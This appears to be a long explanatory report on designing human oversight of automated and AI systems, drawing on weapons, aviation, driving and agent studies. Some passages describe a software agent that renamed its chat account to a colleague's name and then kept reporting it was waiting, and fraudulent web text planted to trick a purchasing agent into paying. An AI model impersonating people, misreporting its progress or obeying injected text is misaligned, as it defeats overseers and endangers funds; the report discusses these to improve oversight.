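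The most detailed account of how to trade these measures off against each other comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It sorts the ways of reducing or compensating for this unpredictability into three types. The last column of the table applies these types to the hospital's cart.

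| Type of control | Autonomous weapon | Hospital cart |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the system | Restrict its targets, area and running time | Cap its speed and confine it to mapped corridors |
| Limits on the environment | Keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Close the service corridor to visitors |
| Supervision | Let a person watch, veto or deactivate it | Let an overseer watch and stop it |

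The right mix of controls depends partly on the environment. Boulanin and colleagues ask how predictable it is, how well users can observe it before and during the operation, whether they can control who enters it, and whether an adversary can interfere. If users cannot predict, observe or control the environment well, they have to rely more on restricting the weapon and supervising it.

Air defence can be too fast for a person to supervise well, so armed forces compensate by tightly limiting the system and its surroundings. They restrict the weapon to a narrow class of targets, such as incoming missiles, and use radar and radio to keep civilian aircraft and ships out of the area.

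Users can also adjust the system's running time. A warship is a military target by nature, so a commander can reasonably assume that it will remain one while the weapon searches. But a house occupied by enemy troops stops being a lawful target when they stop using it. A shorter running time leaves less opportunity for such a change. The hospital could likewise shorten the running time by having a porter check the corridor before each trip instead of once at the start of the night.

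The limits of this kind of compensation are clearest with landmines. Nobody can supervise a mine after laying it, so armies relied on fences, landmarks and warning signs. These measures did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. In towns, users may be unable to keep civilians out of the area.

Supervision has a different weakness in that an adversary may be able to remove it. If a military unit permits a weapon to attack a wide range of targets because a person can always veto an attack, an opponent who jams the communication link removes the veto, while the weapon is still permitted to attack the same targets. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the targets and adding a fail-safe mechanism wherever jamming is possible.

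Legal duties also restrict the trade. Even if a commander clears an area of civilians, the law of armed conflict still requires people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Experts at the study's workshop disagreed about how far this duty extends. Some argued that better technology could reduce the control users need to exercise during an attack, while others argued that the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted all three types of control as a practical minimum.

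The study concludes that most foreseeable uses need all three types of control. It is based on legal and ethical analysis, a review of existing weapons and an exercise in which experts worked through fictional scenarios. It is good evidence that the scheme helps people find gaps in a plan, but it does not measure how much harm each type prevents, so a hospital could not use it to calculate how many barriers make up for one absent overseer.

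Boardman and McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, add in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that limits set in advance require a forecast. They accept that such limits may be the only option when a communication link fails or one person has too many systems to watch. They propose that designers give people enough information to understand the situation the system will probably face while unsupervised. If the environment changes radically, the organisation may have to retest the system and reassess human control, which they expect to be hard to do quickly during a military operation. A hospital that opens a new wing has more time, and could keep the cart out until someone has tested it there.

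### When the overseer is no better placed than the system

The case for human judgement in unfamiliar conditions assumes that the person will judge them better than the system does. Two psychologists, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but arrived at the same two conditions:

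- The environment has to contain regular cues to what is happening or about to happen.
- The expert needs long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that these nurses could detect infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses could not explain how. People who predict the prices of individual shares do not meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help. More experience does not solve this problem, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

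People can learn from regular cues even when those cues don't make outcomes certain. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable. An overseer can likewise become skilled at spotting risky actions, even if many of them would have turned out harmless.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. An overseer who blocks payments and never learns whether they were fraudulent faces a milder version of this problem, because the overseer never discovers which blocks were mistakes and can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

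An environment that makes the system fail may therefore make the overseer fail too, depending on why the system fails. If the cart slips because it has no moisture sensor, supervision helps when the porter can see the puddle.

If the environment has only weak cues, a person may do worse than the software. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Software often does better in these conditions because it applies weak cues consistently, although it is still often wrong. An organisation that lets an overseer override a system in such an environment should check whether the overrides improve results.

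Sometimes the conditions are new to both the system and the person overseeing it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters may not be able to judge from their experience of other fires how long the building will stand.

Experts can often recognise that a case is abnormal before they know what to do about it. Some physicians, for example, notice that a patient fits no familiar category and deliberately search for a diagnosis. An overseer who can safely stop the system may only need to recognise that something is abnormal. However, Kahneman and Klein warn that people are much worse at noticing when their own intuition is unreliable, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that they understand the situation.

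Their conditions also apply to quick, intuitive judgement. An overseer who has an hour can consult a colleague or look something up, and so relies less on intuition. Unfamiliar operating conditions are most dangerous when the overseer also has little time.

An organisation can help the overseer by providing a separate view of the environment. If the hospital's overseer sees only through the cart's camera, dirt on the lens blinds both the cart and the overseer, whereas a camera on the corridor wall would still show the stairs. Relevant experience also helps. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on overseeing automation, cites a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators did better at high-stakes tasks.

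### A fenced warehouse robot and an agent on the open internet

A company that runs a robot inside a fenced warehouse controls most of the robot's conditions. The fence keeps people out, the shelves stay where the map shows them, and the company decides which boxes come in, so testers can cover most of the variation. A switch on the gate can detect a person entering, one of the most dangerous departures from these conditions, and stop the robot.

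The company could justify replacing live supervision with alerts and later review if it had test results for each combination of conditions in its written boundary. Staff should also break those conditions on purpose, by opening the gate, dropping a box in an aisle or covering a sensor, and record whether the robot detects the change and stops. Operating records should show that unexpected conditions are rare. Because the robot's own log omits any unexpected condition it failed to detect, the company also needs a second source, such as incident reports from staff or footage from other cameras.

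A software agent that buys supplies on the open internet visits pages that nobody at the company has seen and whose owners can change them overnight. Some may contain text that a fraudster wrote to trick the agent into sending money. Ten thousand successful purchases would be weak evidence that the agent will resist the next fraudulent page, because the fraudster will look for weaknesses that those purchases didn't expose.

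The company can make the agent's conditions more predictable, like the warehouse's, for example by restricting it to approved suppliers' sites, capping each payment and blocking every other kind of action. Before settling these limits, the team could hold what Klein calls a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the project has been a disaster and takes two minutes to write down why. This may reveal conditions that nobody had listed.

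Evidence for lighter oversight would then have to cover the approved sites. Testers should plant misleading text in product reviews and other places where strangers can write, then measure how often the agent obeys it and how often a monitor raises an alert. They should use examples that the monitor's developers have not seen, since catching familiar tricks does not show that the monitor can detect new ones. The company should repeat the tests when a supplier redesigns its site or the agent's developer updates the model.

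Oversight can also vary between actions. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels to an area than while it is armed and searching for targets. Similarly, the company could let the agent compare prices unsupervised but require approval for a payment to a new recipient. Requiring approval is useful if the approver can check the invoice against a real order and later learns whether the goods arrived. An approver who sees only an unfamiliar website and the agent's summary can't reliably judge the payment, and the company would do better to forbid such payments.

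## Will the overseer understand what is happening?

An overseer with plenty of time and a working stop button can still fail to prevent harm if they don't realise that anything is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this a lack of epistemic access. Overseers have epistemic access if they know enough about the risk, what the system is doing and which action would help. They don't need perfect knowledge. A nurse overseeing an insulin pump must know that the patient is in danger and that halting the pump will help, but doesn't need to know which sensor failed.

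### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. Suppose a nurse watches several insulin pumps on a screen, and one patient's blood glucose has fallen from 7 to 5 millimoles per litre in the last half hour.

- **Perception:** The nurse notices both values and sees that the pump gave a dose an hour ago.
- **Comprehension:** The nurse knows that the patient skipped lunch, and realises that the insulin is still lowering the glucose while no food is raising it.
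- **Projection:** The nurse expects the value to fall below 4, which is too low, in about 15 minutes.

A glucose value of 5 is normal, so an alarm that sounds only outside the normal range would still be silent. The nurse must reach the third level to have a reason to act now.

Overseers can fail at any level, and the remedy depends on the level. A nurse who is busy with another patient may not see the number, and a better display or fewer patients could fix that. A nurse who sees the number but doesn't know about the missed lunch needs more information. A nurse who knows both but expects the glucose to level off may need training, or a line on the screen that extends the trend.

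To measure the three levels, researchers have the nurse work in a simulated ward, then pause the simulation at a moment the nurse can't predict and hide the screens. The nurse answers questions such as what the patient's glucose is, whether the last dose is still working and whether the patient will need help in the next 20 minutes. The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record. This is more objective than asking nurses to rate their own awareness, since people can't report what they failed to notice. However, it interrupts the task, relies partly on memory and is impossible with real patients, so a hospital could use it to compare two screen designs but not to monitor a shift.

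An overseer with a high situation awareness score may still intervene badly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Some of that association may arise because skilled people tend to have better situation awareness and also perform better. A nurse can also foresee the danger and choose the wrong remedy.

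### How automation puts people out of the loop

Automation can lower situation awareness even when every display works. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept.

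Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A driver who chooses each turn has to work out where the car is, but a passenger can look at the same road signs without doing so and may be lost if suddenly asked for directions.

The "loop" in this research differs from the one in Baum and Laux's test. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish a control loop, through which a person directs a system, from an information loop, through which a person stays aware of it. They read Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the information loop. A clerk who must approve every payment but no longer follows the accounts is in the control loop but out of the information loop, and an organisation chart would show only the clerk's place in the control loop.

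More automation may make the problem worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the conclusion of their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They found that a higher degree of automation helps while the automation works but does more damage when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree is higher if the computer has more authority or takes over later stages of the task. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

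The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Result | Experiments that measured it | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
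| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results for situation awareness are the least consistent. Five of the 11 experiments found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

The trade-off was much steeper in experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the agreement between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only nine experiments in total measured such performance, so this figure must rest on very few. A plausible explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they have to choose the actions themselves.

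If this is right, an approval gate can leave the reviewer less informed, because the system has already done the work of choosing the action. A hospital could counter this by having the doctor write down a dose before seeing the pump's calculation. This takes time, so the hospital might reserve it for unusual patients.

### A contrary result from nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments used students, often on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the predicted effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

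Jamieson and Skraaning had given a reason to expect such a result in an earlier exchange. They argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. On this view, we should not expect to deduce how a control-room crew will perform from how students perform on a small task.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not properly test their claim:

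- The automation guided crews through procedures, but the fault was a plant valve that failed to close. The guidance itself kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important. It did not ask what the readings currently were, so a crew could score well from general knowledge.
- The study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.
- With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.
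- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

The first objection matters most for AI oversight. Working guidance may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a working monitor may help a nurse deal with a blocked tube. But an overseer of an AI system mainly has to catch faults in the system itself, and the laboratory experiments are closer to that task in this respect. They provide little evidence, though, of how large the effect is among trained professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question is still open, so an organisation should test its own overseers before it assumes either result.

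### Automation bias and rare faults

An overseer can also misjudge a situation by relying too much on the system, a tendency called automation bias that Article 14 warns about. It can lead to errors of commission, such as a doctor accepting a wrong dose because the pump recommended it, and errors of omission, such as a nurse overlooking a falling glucose value because no alarm has sounded.

Errors of omission are more tempting when a system is reliable. Suppose an AI agent makes 200 requests for approval a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see a harmful request about once every five days. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and on most days will get the same results as a careful colleague. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a reviewer. The organisation needs to know what share of harmful requests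 the reviewer catches, which it can learn by planting errors.

After a hundred correct outputs in a row, the reviewer also has good reason to trust the system more, but wrongly concludes that reading the next one closely is a waste of effort.

Adding a person to an AI system can reduce accuracy. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Accuracy fell where the AI was better than the person and rose where it was not. One explanation is that people who are worse at a task also struggle to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. An overseer who makes a superior system's average results slightly worse might still be useful for preventing a rare disaster, but the organisation would need evidence of this.

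Some overseers miss a fault because they are not watching. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had assigned a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary, but that person was not watching, so nobody was in a position to notice the system's mistake.

The inattentive person had a duty to watch, but the design of the job may also have contributed to such a failure. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need self-control as well as knowledge, and that the job can take away their self-control. They give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little may happen that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. An organisation that designs such a job should expect lapses. It should check whether its overseers are paying attention, since a long record of safe trips does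 not show that anyone was watching.

### What a reviewer of a software agent can see

The overseer of a car can at least look at the road, but the reviewer of a software agent depends on what the software displays, which may be a plan, a single step or a finished result.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in a simulated software company that shows how much this choice matters. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or restored the account's name.

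**A plan** to ask Alex, copy the code and start the server would have looked sensible, because the task required those steps. It would not have mentioned renaming an account. Reviewing a plan can reveal a misunderstood goal or an unacceptable method, but not later departures from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Relying on the plan in this way saves time as long as the agent follows it.

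A reviewer shown **a single step** would have had the best chance of stopping this failure at the request to rename an account, which has no obvious place in the task. The later steps would have been harder to judge, because a message that begins "Hi Alex" looks right unless the reviewer checks the recipient, and each report of waiting looks harmless. Seeing only one step also hides errors in how the steps fit together, including a false assumption the agent made earlier.

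Step-by-step review also creates many approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge each step, the reviewer has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, often while using the agent for their own work. Asking for more approvals can therefore leave the reviewer understanding less about each one.

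**A finished result** would have shown that the agent had failed, since there was no server, but it would not have shown the renamed account. An overseer who reviews only results does not see side effects, and may not see how the agent reached an answer that looks acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests, although a test catches only the errors its author thought to look for.

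Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter had shut down the directing agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who read only that answer could have mistaken it for the agents' conclusion.

### Whether a reviewer could have found the error

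Wang and colleagues also traced where each error began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred within the first 18 per cent of the run. The median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run. A reviewer who waits for a visible symptom will therefore often intervene after the agents have built many further steps on the mistake.

In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the log contained a message or observation that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that a person, or a separate program that reads the log and raises an alert, could have caught many of the errors.

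The study has several limitations. An AI model, Claude, did the detailed annotation and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's findings with human labels for most of the runs, but those labels identify the decisive mistake, which may come later than the first mistake. The study also covers only failed runs. If successful runs contain just as many apparent contradictions, a reviewer who followed up each one would spend most of their time on false leads. The study also estimated which safeguards could have reached each error, but did not run them.

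A company may keep complete logs that are too long for anyone to review. Wang and colleagues left out seven logs that exceeded 200,000 characters because, they say, neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

Showing overseers more of what the system is doing doesn't always help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that operators benefited from displays that showed what the automation of individual plant components was doing, but could not reproduce the benefit in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. A software agent is more like the automation in the third experiment.

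The source of the information may matter more than the amount. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore says people should be able to check success, compliance with rules and important side effects using evidence other than the agent's own report. In the chat example, a list of changed accounts would have exposed the renaming at once.

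By this standard, a less capable agent can be easier to oversee. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that navigates an account using screenshots. The coding agent leaves an exact list of changed lines, and anyone can rerun the tests. An organisation choosing between agents should consider how well its reviewers can check each agent's work, as well as how often the agent succeeds.

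Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to add pauses at important points and build displays that help a returning overseer catch up. They ask deployers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. These proposals follow from research on attention and automation, but theirs is a position paper and does not test the proposals on agents. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, that organisations can achieve effective oversight only by repeatedly evaluating and revising a design. A company could start with one of these measures and see whether its reviewers catch more errors.

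### What each method demands of the overseer

The five oversight methods require people to understand different things at different times.

| Method | What the overseer has to understand | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | What this action will do, given everything that came before it | Accepting the system's choice without forming a view |
| Live supervision | The current state and where it is heading, throughout the operation | Losing attention when nothing happens |
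| Alert-triggered intervention | What caused the alert and what will happen next | Taking silence as proof that all is well |
| Retrospective review | Where an error began and whether it will recur | Relying on the system's own account |
| Limits set in advance | Which situations could arise and what the system could do in them | Overlooking a situation |

Live supervision demands the most of the overseer, who needs all three levels of situation awareness all the time. It suits tasks that keep the overseer busy enough to stay alert but leave time to think. With an approval gate, the reviewer needs that awareness only when a request arrives, but may have to rebuild it for every request. The gate works best when decisions are few and important and the reviewer can check the evidence independently.

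A person who answers alerts can do other work between them, so they start each one with little idea of what has happened. The alert should therefore include the recent history. "Glucose 5, falling by 2 every half hour, no lunch recorded" lets a nurse start at the second level of awareness, whereas a nurse who sees only a flashing light has to start at the first and look for these facts. The monitor also has to detect the problem before it can raise an alert, so the nurse's understanding can't make up for a monitor that only checks whether glucose is in the normal range.

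Reviewers working after an event can consult records and colleagues, and comparing many cases may reveal a pattern that no single case would. But because they know how each case ended, they may overestimate how obvious the warning signs were at the time. People who set limits in advance do not need to follow events as they happen, but they have to anticipate them much further ahead than any other overseer.

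A hospital with one nurse for 40 pumps should not expect that nurse to follow every patient's glucose. It could set a maximum dose for each patient, program the monitor to alert the nurse when glucose is low or falling rapidly, and still require the nurse's approval for doses that are unusual for that patient.

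## How quickly can a person respond?

An overseer responds in four stages: noticing a sign of trouble, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage can be slow for a different reason. An overseer who has left the desk notices an alert late. A louder alarm would shorten that delay, but not the later ones. The overseer may then need a minute to work out which of several AI agents the alert concerns, may hesitate to halt a system that earns the company money, or may try to halt it and find that their login has expired.

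An average response time can hide responses that are too slow to prevent harm. In the earlier example, the overseer of the hospital's cart had 29 seconds to understand an alert and decide whether to stop the cart. Suppose one overseer always takes 20 seconds, while another takes 10 seconds for 95 alerts in 100 and 60 seconds for the other five. The second overseer is faster on average, at 12.5 seconds, but responds too late to stop the cart falling down the stairs for one alert in 20. The first is always in time. An organisation should therefore compare the time available with its overseers' slowest plausible responses, and also plan for nobody responding.

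### Takeover times in automated cars

Researchers have often measured response time in automated cars, because the driver may need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. It includes 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with many short times and a few very long ones. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

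Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in the driver's situation | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device while the car drives | +1.33 s |
| Taking over for the second time, not the first | −1.00 s |
| Hearing a warning instead of only seeing one | −1.41 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |

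The last two results are each based on five or fewer studies. Drivers who have more time take longer to respond because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Response time therefore depends on how urgent the situation seems as well as on the person's ability.

Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, which probably shortened their response times. This should concern anyone who relies on drills, because an overseer who faces a first real emergency after six quiet months is more like a driver taking over for the first time than a practiced one.

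The averages also leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show how much time is safe. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where a slow response puts nobody in danger.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control in non-emergency handovers. The 26 participants either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. Individual response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

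These drivers had no need to hurry, so 25.7 seconds does not show how slow they would be in an emergency. But they knew to expect a request because one came every 30 to 45 seconds, while a driver on a real motorway might go an hour without any. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for the whole range of drivers. They warn that a lead time taken from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, could make people swerve or brake harshly during a routine handover.

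### Acting before understanding

A takeover time ends when the driver first operates the car's controls. In several experiments, drivers counted as having taken over once they had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 per cent. A driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. Researchers also record when drivers look up and when their hands reach the wheel, but these times don't show what the drivers have understood.

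Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering too hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger.

Recovering from another task may take much longer than grabbing the wheel. Saghafian and colleagues cite an earlier review's figure of about 27 seconds for a person to recover from a secondary task before taking over. That is ten times the average in the meta-analysis, but the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things.

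The difference affects how an organisation should measure its own overseers' response times. Someone supervising a software agent may be able to press "pause" within three seconds of an alert but need ten minutes to find out what the agent has done. The organisation only has to count the three seconds if pausing is always safe, but it also has to count the ten minutes if the overseer must choose the right correction while the agent keeps running.

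### What the car does if the driver does not answer

Designers can also plan for a driver who never responds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

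When the system cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The regulation prescribes what happens next:

- The car keeps driving, and turns off any film or other activity on its built-in displays.
- After 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more insistent.
- If the driver still has not taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a halt in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
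- Once it has stopped, it does not move again without manual input.

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop in time even if the driver never responds. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, it stops after another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. The car might already have stopped by the time the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took the wheel.

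The car also has to check beforehand that the driver could respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, and it issues a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. These signs can show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver has understood the traffic.

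An organisation could copy this arrangement for an AI agent that makes purchases. When the agent encountered a case it could not handle, it would alert an employee, alert a second person if the first did not answer, and suspend its purchases if nobody replied within ten minutes. A slow response would then prolong the suspension rather than let a bad purchase through. This works only if the agent recognises when it needs help and stopping is safe.

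### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment of its 737 MAX airliner relied on pilots responding quickly. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

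The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS input and take "immediate action" to counter it. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this rating determined how much protection the design needed.

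The NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediate" meant. CBS News, reporting on a later congressional investigation, says Boeing assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. Courthouse News quotes the investigators' report as attributing the four seconds to federal guidelines, which is consistent with Boeing telling the NTSB that it had followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). CBS News also reports that one of Boeing's test pilots needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic".

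Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that caused the movement on the real flights. The pilots in the simulator could feel the nose dropping and see a wheel in the cockpit turning. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of these problems to deal with first. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order.

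The outcome also depended on the crew. On the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, different pilots faced the same fault. After MCAS pushed the nose down several times, they used two switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The next crew repeatedly countered MCAS as it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, but they did not stop it from activating again. In the NRC's terms for nuclear plants, the right response was feasible but not reliable.

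The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigators. Its findings show that Boeing tested the wrong conditions, but not how much of the delay the alerts caused.

A system can remain dangerous even if nearly all operators respond in time. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports figures that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee, gave at a hearing. After the first Max crash, the FAA concluded that 99 crews in 100 would react successfully within 10 seconds. It still projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody corrected the fault. A large fleet makes so many flights that a recurring fault will eventually occur on one whose crew doesn't react successfully in time.

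A company that tests its overseers with one clear alert repeats Boeing's mistake. If an AI agent starts sending wrong orders, the overseer may face payment errors, angry customers and three different monitoring alerts at once. A realistic drill would simulate all of them. The NTSB also recommends displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Similarly, the company could put "Pause the agent" above the list of alerts.

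### Waiting for a busy overseer

An overseer who handles each request quickly may still respond late because other requests came first. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate for one overseer:

*Mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))*

Here λ is the average number of requests arriving per minute, and μ is the average number the overseer can handle per minute. Suppose a request takes one minute on average, so μ is 1. If a request arrives every two minutes on average, λ is 0.5 and the mean wait is 0.5 / (1 × 0.5), or 1 minute. If λ rises to 0.9, the mean wait is 0.9 / (1 × 0.1), or 9 minutes.

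| Requests per minute | Share of time the overseer is busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 min | 4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 4 min | 29% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 9 min | 55% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 19 min | 74% |

The wait grows so fast because requests arrive unevenly. An overseer who is busy half the time soon clears a cluster of requests, but one who is busy 90 per cent of the time has little spare capacity to catch up. Assigning more work to an overseer who is idle for half the shift therefore slows responses, because it uses up that spare capacity. Adding a second overseer to the same queue cuts the mean wait at 0.9 requests a minute from 9 minutes to about 15 seconds.

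The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate below what the overseer can handle. It also assumes that the overseer takes them in order of arrival, that none drop out, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every request took exactly one minute, the mean waits would be half as long.

The most dangerous assumption is that requests for help arrive independently. A single cause can make many systems ask for help at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did with driverless taxis. The average request rate over a month may look harmless even when the queue on the worst day is far longer than the formula predicts. Overseers may also work more slowly when tired, or faster and less carefully when they see a long queue.

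### How many systems one person can oversee

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate called fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate. It uses the neglect time, during which a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which the person then needs to get it going again:

*Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time*

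If a hospital cart runs for 9 minutes on average and then needs a minute of help, the fan-out is 10. While the person helps one cart, the other nine keep working.

This upper limit assumes a perfectly even schedule, in which each cart needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. If the times vary as randomly as in the queue above, a person with ten carts is busy 83 per cent of the time, and a cart that needs help waits about two minutes on average. With five carts, the average wait falls to about half a minute.

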